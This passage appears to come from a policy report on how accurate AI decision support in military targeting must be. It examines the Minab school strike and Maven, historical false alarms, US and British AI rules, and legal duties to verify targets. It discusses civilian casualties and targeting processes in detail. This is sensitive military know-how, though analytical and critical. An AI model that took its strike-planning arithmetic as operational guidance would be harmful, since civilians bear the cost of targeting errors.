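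The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering data by hand. Its replacement is years behind schedule. The same Bloomberg report describes an effort that began in 2017 to update several thousand outdated targets in North Korea. Updating the critical ones took more than a year, much longer than staff had to prepare for the war with Iran.

CNN reported in July that the databases had in fact flagged many records as old. According to Aydogan's (2026) summary of that report, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until last, and commanders set the remaining alerts aside to save time. Antena 3's Romanian summary, *Culisele atacului american*, adds that a senior officer had to approve any target that carried such an alert. If this is right,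 the automatic check worked and people overrode it. The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published a letter from senators that makes the same claim, but all these versions rely on CNN's three sources, so they do not confirm one another.

The fullest account is another Bloomberg investigation, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry described an accumulation of small failures. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Using Maven, staff did much of the work on target lists in several minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. The old record of the Minab site went into Maven with the others, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

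At that pace, even a very low error rate will probably produce a mistake. If each of 1,000 targets has a 0.1 percent chance of being a civilian site, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them is one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

The Minab site was also not reviewed by anyone from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams. By these officials' account, the Pentagon had cut those teams by about 90 percent, and the team at Central Command, which ran the war, had gone from ten people to one. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have caught the error. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, cites current and former officials who think the civilian-protection programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year,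 though their claim is about many strikes, not this one. According to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the department's civilian-protection centre scrapped a records database and began developing an AI assistant as it lost most of its staff.

Commanders could have ordered target vetting, a further check in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a target is. US doctrine makes this step optional, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that it remains unclear whether anyone ordered it for Iran. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

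### Whether AI contributed to the strike

Early accounts blamed people. In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was probably a common human one and unlikely to have come from new technology. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign. The military picks fixed targets such as the Minab base from lists that people have compiled over decades, and mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school.

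Six months later, Bloomberg's sources attributed a larger role to AI. They said some Central Command personnel had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag old information and inconsistencies. The officials could not explain where this expectation came from. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

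Palantir's claim that the software did what the contract required and the officials' claim that people relied on it too much can both be true. Nobody claims that image-recognition software misidentified the school as a barracks, so Maven's 60 percent figure has no bearing on the case. People failed to update a record, and the software passed it on. Some of those who received the record apparently assumed that, because it was in the system, someone or something had checked it.

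The evidence for the old record is stronger than the evidence for overreliance. Several news organisations, apparently with different sources, have reported the old record, and the satellite images fit it. The claim of overreliance comes from a single investigation with unnamed sources, some of whom may prefer to spread the blame. But those sources were involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, whereas the officials quoted in March spoke when it had barely begun. Albergotti's claim that AI would have prevented the error is untested. Software can compare new images with old ones only if someone supplies the new images. And if CNN's sources are right, commanders already had warnings and did not act on them.

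According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These appear similar to the check that some users thought they already had.

The Pentagon's findings would resolve much of this. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but that by early July the Pentagon had still not ordered the usual detailed review by the Defense Intelligence Agency. One official said the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. In mid-October, sources told Bloomberg that officials intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The elections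 have passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to hand it over.

People have made nearly the same mistake without AI. In May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after CIA officers misidentified the building as a Yugoslav military supply office. The embassy had moved there in 1996, but the databases still listed its old address. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that the reviews meant to catch such errors had relied on the same databases. One intelligence officer doubted the target and tried unsuccessfully to warn others. An agency that required AI only to match the 1999 process would accept the same weakness.

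### False alarms that independent evidence stopped

In several nuclear false alarms between 1979 and 1983, officers had a second source of information without the same fault and consulted it in time.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters, the bomber command and the Pentagon all showed a large Soviet missile attack. The cause was a test scenario running on the live warning computer. The screens agreed only because the same computer fed them all. The air force launched interceptors, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert.

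A faulty computer chip caused the next alarm, on 3 June 1980. It put false numbers into messages to the command centres, where screens showed changing missile counts that did not match one another. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors again showed no attack. The fault recurred three days later.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to judge because the fault was in the sensor. A satellite system reported first one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar showed nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because radar could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

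Simple arithmetic shows why the second source's independence matters so much. Suppose satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the causes are unrelated, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days. Now suppose both send their data through one computer, which falsely reports an attack from both on one day in 10,000. That computer alone produces about 100 times as many joint false alarms as the two sensors do by coincidence. Adding a third sensor that reports through the same computer would barely reduce the total.

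Requiring two sources to agree also means missing more real attacks. If each source independently detects 95 percent of them, both detect only about 90 percent. A warning staff can reduce this problem by raising readiness when either source reports an attack, while requiring both before anyone takes an irreversible step. A wrong strike can't be undone, so approval of a nominated target should require a second source.

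In the Minab case, the analyst's remark, recent satellite images and the school's website all contradicted the targeting record, but there was no dependable way for this information to reach the person approving the strike.

### Standards for components and for the whole process

A component standard sets the required performance of one part, such as the recall of an image detector. A whole-process standard limits errors in the final result, such as the share of approved targets that turn out to be civilian sites. The cases suggest that a process can fail badly even when its software meets its specification.

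During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in Barisha, Syria, a strike on a vehicle killed two men and maimed a third. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on a book by Manson, reports that Maven detected the vehicle, which US personnel had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. The survivor said the men were farm workers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim. If they were civilians, the detection was still a true positive because there was a vehicle, and the mistake was judging it to be a threat, which a test of vehicle detection would not measure.

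Software can also fail because people use it outside the conditions its designers assumed. In February 1991, a Patriot missile battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's clock lost a tiny fraction of a second at every tick. The designers had expected crews to run the battery for a few hours at a time, and it would have passed a test of that length. But it had been on for about 100 hours, and the error had grown to a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place.

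Ding (2024) attributes a malfunction of the Patriot's computer to a disconnect between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its software. Ding's study of four other accidents, including the USS Vincennes shootdown, argues that the choices procurement officials and contractors made during development played a central role. That argument fits the reports about Maven, whose users appear to have expected a check that the supplier says it never agreed to provide. Following an old record through the entire process might have exposed this gap, whereas testing the software against its contract would not have.

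The table gives invented figures for such a process. Ten of 1,000 records wrongly describe a civilian site as military, and each of three successive checks is meant to catch them.

| Wrong targets left after three checks | Each check catches 80% | Each check catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Checks independent | 0.08 | 1.25 |
| Checks share the same data and miss the same records | 2 | 5 |

If the checks are independent, 10 × 0.2³, or 0.08, wrong targets remain per list on average, or about one in every 12 lists of this length. If all three checks rely on the same old data, the second and third catch nothing that the first missed, and two wrong targets remain on every list. Haste makes both processes worse. A better image detector would not change these numbers unless it used new images, because the error is in the record.

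Component standards are still useful because they are cheaper to test against, reveal faults before engineers connect the parts, and let a buyer reject a bad product. They also help after a failure, since an agency that knows only that 2 of 1,000 approved targets were wrong does not know what to repair. A sound approach is to set a limit on the final error rate and then assign each part of the work, including the check for old data, to a named supplier or office.

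An agency can test a whole process in an exercise, without waiting for a war. A separate team could add civilian sites with outdated military labels to a target list and count how many reach final approval. Staffing and pace should match those of a real campaign. By the arithmetic used earlier for launchers, the process would have to catch 59 of 59 planted sites to show with 95 percent confidence that it catches at least 95 percent of errors of that kind. The result would cover only the kinds of error the team planted, and Minab and Belgrade are good guides to which kinds to include.

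### Why cases cannot give error rates

The public usually cannot calculate an error rate for AI in military operations because it knows neither how many errors occurred nor how many times an error could have occurred.

Often nobody outside the military knows which strikes involved AI. After US strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. The military later admitted one civilian casualty. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But when reporters asked about AI's part in the strikes, Central Command said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026). Shabibi notes that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified.

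Comparing the periods before and after a system is deployed avoids this problem but creates others. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises Airwars data on alleged US strikes in Somalia for the two years either side of Maven's introduction there in December 2017.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
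| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, which illustrates the earlier point about the volume of work. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and more deaths per strike account for the other 19. The share of strikes with civilian casualties rose from about 9 of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, a change small enough to be due to chance. The United States had also loosened its rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived. The data do not support the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, but they are weak evidence that it made them more dangerous.

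The war with Iran involved more strikes, but the count of errors is unreliable. The White House said that all of the more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days were legitimate, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, although news organisations documented the destruction of civilian facilities. If the school had been the only mistake, the error rate would have been below 0.01 percent. An error rate of 1 percent would mean about 130 mistakes. The known cases are compatible with any rate in that range or above it, because investigators are much more likely to examine a strike that kills many children than one that destroys an empty warehouse the military mistook for an arms depot.

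The nuclear false alarms, by contrast, are famous because independent evidence stopped them, so this selected set cannot show how often such evidence would stop a false alarm.

The military could calculate an error rate if it recorded what part AI played in each nomination and had a separate office re-examine a random sample of past strikes using the best intelligence now available. If a sample of 300 strikes from the Iran campaign contained no wrong targets, the earlier calculation for trials without a failure would put the error rate below about 1 percent. That would still allow for up to 130 wrong targets among the 13,000.

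## What official rules require

Published US and British rules do not set a minimum accuracy for AI decision support. Most either require agencies to test and audit their systems or set out principles such as reliability, and they let whoever runs each system decide how accurate it must be. The US rules are also unsettled, because in June 2026 the White House withdrew an important part of them, and little of what it ordered as a replacement seems to be public.

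### Standards written for human analysts

Graders score US intelligence reports against Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Under the eighth of its nine tradecraft standards, analysts should make the most accurate judgements they can with the information available, and should not avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. The directive sets no maximum error rate or required Brier score. An evaluator who held machine-written reports to analysts' standards, as Ish and colleagues suggest, would therefore have only a principle for judging accuracy.

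The only relevant numbers in the directive define probability terms. In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for government analysts, has issued a similar scale called the Probability Yardstick.

| US term | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
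| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

An event with a 40 percent chance is "unlikely" in an American report and a "realistic possibility" in a British one. The British scale also has gaps, so no term on it covers a calculated probability of 22 percent. Software that drafts reports for both countries needs to use the right scale for each report.

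Neither scale requires analysts to be right at the stated rate, though an agency could easily use either one to test calibration. If US analysts called 200 events "very likely", between 160 and 190 of them should have happened. If only 140 did, the analysts were overconfident. The same test would work on software. The test depends on people using the scale, however, and a practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief thinks analysts seldom do, and calls the scale restrictive and cumbersome.

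A principle can have consequences even if it sets no numerical threshold. CIA (2026) announced in February that its director had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products because they failed tradecraft standards and lacked political independence. A presidential advisory board had picked them out of hundreds. Such a decision rests on the reviewers' judgement, and outsiders have no error count to check it against.

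Some writers want to adapt the directive to AI. McMahon (2024) tested AI against two of the directive's standards and wants a revision that clarifies who owns the analysis. *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, in The Cipher Brief, recommends that analysts record the data that went into an AI system, their prompts and their reasons for choosing the model. Those records would help a reviewer trace an error to its source, but they would not determine how many errors are acceptable.

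### The intelligence directive on AI

The main rule for AI in US intelligence is Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. A later technical amendment brought it into line with orders ending federal diversity programmes. The amendment removed the intelligence community's diversity chief from the officials to consult about bias listed in the original text, ODNI's *ICD 505*.

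The directive consists almost entirely of procedures. Each agency must:

- approve an AI system for the particular use it has in mind
- keep testing for unexpected shifts in performance, either continuously or at intervals it chooses
- audit its systems periodically and let its own staff verify the results
- give at least 30 days' notice of an expected change that could seriously disrupt another agency's work
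- tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operations prevent it.

A separate sourcing standard, which MeriTalk describes in *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data, AI Services Guidelines*, covers how officers should cite AI-generated reports.

The continued testing is meant to maintain "necessary performance", which the directive does not define. Suppose an agency tests a launcher detector every year and finds that recall has dropped from 90 to 80 percent. The agency has complied with the testing rule, but the directive gives it no way to decide whether 80 percent is enough. Agencies must also respond when performance falls outside what they expected. That rule makes sense only if someone has written the expectation down, which the directive does not require.

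Agencies may also waive the minimum risk practices. They must report each waiver to the community's chief AI officer within three days, but they do not need that officer's permission first, and the directive lists no acceptable grounds for a waiver. Reporting after the fact is a reasonable compromise in an emergency, but it is a weaker control on an agency that waives the same practice every year.

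Staff must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace AI findings "when appropriate". This gives analysts authority, but the experiments with human-machine teams suggest that using it is harder than granting it. An analyst with 20 seconds per item has little opportunity to challenge a finding. The directive does not require agencies to measure how often analysts overturn findings, although this would be easy to do. If analysts rejected none of 10,000 findings and an audit of those findings put the error rate at 3 percent, analysts would have let through about 300 errors that they had the authority to reject.

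Free public AI that an agency uses unmodified, on the same terms as everyone else, is exempt from all of these requirements except the risk-management provisions. The requirement for continued testing may therefore not cover an analyst's use of a free chatbot, even though the supplier can change the model at any time.

### Performance objectives in the statute

Congress came closer to requiring numerical standards. Section 3334m of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title requires the Director of National Intelligence to establish minimum guidelines for evaluating the performance of AI models. It says the guidelines might include conditions for monitoring, retraining or retiring models, documented performance objectives, rules for audits, and conditions for testing against attack. It also says they should specify how to develop the performance objectives and enforce them in contracts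 with outside suppliers.

A contract that followed this closely might require 95 percent recall on a fresh sample every quarter, give the supplier 60 days to retrain a model that fell short, and end the model's use if it failed again. Congress did not set the 95 percent threshold, so an agency writing such a clause would almost certainly have to choose one itself.

The law requires the Director to issue guidelines on evaluation, but the words "such as by" introduce the list of what they should contain, so the Director could argue that the listed items are only examples. Directive 505, which cites this law among its authorities, covers audits and continued testing but contains no conditions for retiring a model and no method for writing objectives into contracts. The Director may have addressed both in later guidance, some of which could be classified.

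Another provision is relevant to the confusion over what Maven was supposed to check. The Director must set minimum guidelines for tracking which other systems and processes depend on a model when an agency retrains or retires it. For example, an office that withdraws a translation model should know which alarms and summaries use its translations.

### Choosing the metric by risk

The same statute ties the Director's policies to the intelligence community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework* (2020) or its successor. The framework is a set of questions for people who buy, build and use AI. One question is what level of performance they require, on a metric such as precision, recall or accuracy, given the system's purpose and potential risks.

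This order is right because it makes the team consider what an error would do before picking a number. But the framework is guidance, and a team could answer the question by setting a very low level and recording its reasons. Whether anyone rejects a bad answer depends on the agency's approval process.

### What replaced the 2024 memorandum

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaces President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 of October 2024 and rescinds it "and associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly includes the risk framework issued with the Biden memorandum, since Directive 505 calls the framework a companion document. The 2020 ethics framework probably remains in effect, because it is older than the Biden memorandum and has its own support in the statute.

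The 2024 framework also set no accuracy figure, but it covered decision support directly. It barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing of the system and oversight of the results by trained people. It also barred intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they carried a warning to the reader. Its minimum practices for high-impact uses included testing in realistic conditions.

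Directive 505 requires the intelligence community's own risk framework to include at least the restrictions and minimum practices of the two 2024 documents, which the President has since rescinded. The directive probably remains in force, because it rests on several statutes and because NSPM-11 orders agencies to update their policies only after new guidance arrives. Still, an official who wanted to skip a minimum practice could now argue that no waiver is needed, since the practice has been rescinded. ExecutiveGov's *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology* reports that ODNI is working on a new policy blueprint and standards for AI.

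Assurance is one of the four pillars of NSPM-11, which requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". This definition is sound, but someone else has to specify the requirement and the conditions. The memorandum set deadlines of 3 September for a new governance policy and 3 October for standard test methods. Officials were to submit the methods for review and then publish them "where appropriate", so the methods may exist without being public.

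EPIC, a privacy group, accuses the memorandum of paying lip service to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a more cautious stance by an administration that had begun by dismantling AI rules. Both readings have some support in the memorandum, which orders agencies to remove barriers to rapid deployment and also to test rigorously. The test methods should show which instruction officials took more seriously.

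### The Pentagon's change of emphasis

The Pentagon had already changed its emphasis in a January 2026 memo, which committed it to becoming an "AI-first" force. In the memo, the Pentagon set a goal of deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It judged the risks of moving too slowly to be greater than those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully follow their users' intentions. Thirty days is enough to test a model seriously on one task. If marking the model's plans takes 100 hours, five experts can finish in three working days. But 30 days is far too short to test every use that more than a million people might find for a general-purpose chatbot.

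Older guidance remains alongside this policy, but its effect has been uneven. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets or support tactical decisions. It asked about six tenets of responsible AI the Pentagon set out in 2021, including verification and real-time monitoring.

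Most of the teams had taken at least first steps, and some projects were at an early stage. But four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 300, but they show that a principle can exist for five years and still be missing from a project's requirements, where a performance level would have to appear. The tenets are in a memo, and the review's director, Alissa Czyz, pointed out that a memo is not a department instruction. The division that teaches project teams about the tenets had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February.

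### Whether Directive 3000.09 covers decision support

The Pentagon's best-known rule in this area is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive covers fully autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They argue that such software shapes decisions before a person is involved, and that policymakers have paid it little attention because they presume it preserves human judgement.

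The directive mostly supports their reading. It governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems" and defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A platform that produces a list for staff to approve does not meet that definition.

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to identify possible targets, point them out to an operator and help prioritize them, provided that the operator decides which to engage. Decision support systems do the same jobs. A recognition program built into an armed drone therefore falls under the directive, while the same program running on a headquarters server probably does not, even if it makes the same mistakes. A lawyer could argue for wider coverage, since the Pentagon's dictionary counts a weapon's "related equipment"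 as part of the weapon system. But it would be a stretch to count a platform that combines 150 data sources as related equipment for every missile it helps to aim.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close the gap by treating the software kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how a revised directive would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations as well as by weapons.

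Extending the directive would change less than this debate implies. The directive requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who take countermeasures, and its guidelines are meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but it doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. If the Pentagon simply reclassified Maven as semi-autonomous, the testing rules would apply to it but the senior review still would not.

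Besides reclassification, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI targeting, keeping readable records of the system's reasoning, requiring legal reviews, and having operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the process. At the Iran campaign's pace of 1,000 targets a day, if each target went through three ten-minute reviews, the operators' reviews would take 500 hours of work daily, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. A military operating at that pace could probably find the reviewers, but it would have to plan for them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also don't set a limit on how many wrong targets the reviewers may miss.

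NSPM-11 ordered an updated directive by early September. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to consult. Outsiders can't easily judge how the Pentagon applies it because officials have disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

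### Britain's rules on dependable AI

Britain has avoided the problem of scope. Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, from systems that guide vehicles to those that draft memos. It therefore covers decision support systems whether or not they count as weapons.

JSP 936 implements five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. The reliability principle requires systems to perform within acceptable parameters, which the ministry must review and test regularly, particularly when a system learns or moves to a new setting. Each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, and projects with greater ethical risk need approval from someone more senior.

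The word "parameters" implies that someone will write down limits for each system, which goes further than Directive 505's "necessary performance". But the ministry sets no common level, so a British project team and an American one could adopt the same detector for the same job, follow their own rules and require quite different recall. In a joint headquarters, the weaker standard would in practice apply to both countries, because their officers would work from the same list of detections.

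### Feasible precautions in the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict applies to attacks regardless of an agency's policy. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing how to attack, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

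Britain's statement on ratifying the protocol defines "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. It adds that commanders have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them. Whether a decision is lawful therefore depends on what the commander knew or should have found out, not on whether it turned out well.

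The standard illustration is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him, which they did not. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because the situation as it appeared to him could have justified the decision, even though he may have been mistaken. Later courts have stressed that the commander's view must also be reasonable. In the 2003 Galić case, about the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected excessive civilian casualties.

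No treaty expresses these requirements as a percentage. Under the protocol, a commander who doubts whether a school or a house is in military use must presume that it is not, but the text does not define how much uncertainty amounts to doubt. A threshold of 91 percent, like the one calculated earlier for a targeting staff, may be a sensible policy, but meeting it does not guarantee legal protection.

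The nearest thing to an error rate in this law is in a 2000 report by a committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, including the attack on the Chinese embassy. The committee reasoned that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a small number of failures does not necessarily prove them inadequate. It gave no figure for "very high", and its report was advice to a prosecutor, not a judgment. The reasoning protects a commander whose generally sound process failed once, but gives much less protection to one who already knew that the process had a particular weakness, such as old records.

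A system's measured error rate matters legally because it is part of the information available to the commander. Suppose a commander knows that 10 percent of a system's nominations are wrong, and that an independent check takes ten minutes per target and catches 80 percent of the errors. Checking a list of 50 targets would take a little over eight hours of staff time and reduce the expected number of wrong targets from five to one. If the targets are fixed buildings that will still be there tomorrow, it is hard to argue that the check is infeasible. If one of them is a launcher about to fire, checking that target may well be impossible. An unchecked attack based on the same error rate could therefore be lawful against the launcher but not against the buildings.

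Faster software makes "feasible" harder to interpret. It saves staff hours, which should make more verification practicable. But if the commander uses those hours to strike more targets, each target gets as little attention as before. Commanders may have good military reasons for a fast opening campaign, and the law allows them to weigh those reasons. Still, it would be strange if a commander could reduce the duty to verify just by adding targets. According to UN investigators, US forces failed in that duty at Minab.

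### Fixed limits and case-by-case approval

A rule-maker could put a number in the rules, such as a ban on any targeting aid whose nominations are wrong more than 1 percent of the time. The strongest reason to do so is that officials would choose the number before they need the system. In the first week of a war, officials will want the software to be good enough, and an approver without a set limit has little basis for refusing. A published limit also gives outsiders something to check. The GAO asked whether projects followed broad tenets and received answers that are hard to interpret, whereas under a 1 percent limit it could have asked for the test results.

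The Pentagon has tried setting a fixed limit for another technology. In 2008 it decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. In 2017, when it still lacked enough replacements, it abandoned the deadline and let senior commanders approve the use of older weapons. A fixed number does not bind a government that controls the rule, but this one made the change visible, because officials had to sign a new policy that anyone could compare with the old one.

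Unexploded bomblets are much easier to regulate than AI decision support because they are one kind of failure, which testers can count on the ground. A single limit for AI would have to cover translation, the ranking of reports and target nomination. If it were strict enough for target nomination, analysts would lose useful search tools. Loosening it to allow those tools would be reckless for target nomination. Suppliers would also have an incentive to meet the limit by testing on easy images.

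Case-by-case approval avoids this by fitting the decision to the use, as Directive 505 does. Approvers can also take account of what happens if the system is not available. Under a September 2026 Pentagon memo on defences against drones, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and approvers will issue interim or time-limited approvals where tests point to low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo does not cover decision support, but the approach would suit some of it, because a base under drone attack may be better off with a detector that has passed half its tests than with none.

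Other parts of that memo would suit AI decision support poorly. The memo requires approvers to use another service's test results to speed up decisions for commanders who face the same threat, and it requires a signed explanation for any refusal. But a launcher detector that performs well in one theatre may not do so in another, even against the same threat. Requiring an explanation only for refusals also makes approval the easier choice for a busy official. Requiring a signed reason for approvals as well would remove that bias.

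Case-by-case approval also requires enough people to examine the cases. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and its responsible-AI division had three people. Sending a decision to a senior official doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any airstrike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that they proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he approved them all. The rule could still have prevented some strikes, since commanders may have dropped weaker proposals before submitting them, but nobody can tell from the record whether the review itself changed anything.

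That Iraq rule combined a number with individual judgement, and a similar combination seems the best choice for AI. The general rule would let the required performance level vary, but every approval would have to state a level chosen before the test, the reason for it, and the point at which use must stop. An official could approve a detector with 85 percent recall for a base that has no alternative. She would have to record the 85 percent figure, and if recall fell to 75 percent, the approval would lapse unless someone signed a new one. American agencies could adopt this without waiting for Congress, since section 3334m already provides for documented performance objectives and Directive 505 requires approval for each use.

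## How accountability changes what error is acceptable

An official who signs for a performance level has to answer for the errors it allows. This duty can make one system acceptable and another unacceptable even if both are wrong equally often. Suppose two programs each propose 500 targets, 20 of them wrong. One program stores the source and date of every record it used, while the other gives only a score. In each case, a strike based on a ten-year-old record hits a clinic. The agency with the stored records can reduce further errors by finding the other targets that rely on equally old data and checking them before anyone attacks. The agency with only the scores must either drop all its remaining targets or run the same risk again.

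### What British officials wanted before relying on AI

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports that senior British officials wanted much more assurance about AI than about their usual sources. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise where 16 senior officials talked through a simulated election security crisis using invented output from a plausible AI classifier.

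The 16 officials examined this output much more closely than they normally examine other intelligence. All were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret. A minority asked how the system's makers had trained and tested it and how it had performed in the past. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One participant knew so little about AI that they "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

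The officials trusted AI more to identify events than to determine their causes. They would start an investigation based on its output, but would not take high-stakes action on that output alone. This distinction seems sensible. If a classifier flags 400 accounts for posting the same false claim within an hour, an analyst can check the posts. If its output indicates that a foreign government organised them to reduce turnout, she needs evidence about who controlled the accounts and why, which the posts may not contain.

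They also wanted corroboration from sources that people could interpret. As in the nuclear false alarms, a second source helps only if it does not share the first one's fault. Hughes and colleagues warn that corroborating AI output by hand could use up the time the AI saves.

Hughes and colleagues propose accreditation at two levels to provide the missing assurance. A central programme would check that a system meets minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and that it has a record of its known biases. Each agency would then approve the system for a particular problem, using a process accredited by the central programme. Britain had no agreed minimum technical standards for government AI at the time. The proposal does not set a maximum error rate, so agencies would still have to choose one for each use. Accreditation would also need to expire. Hughes and colleagues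 cite research in which 91 percent of machine-learning models got worse over time as new data drifted away from the training data.

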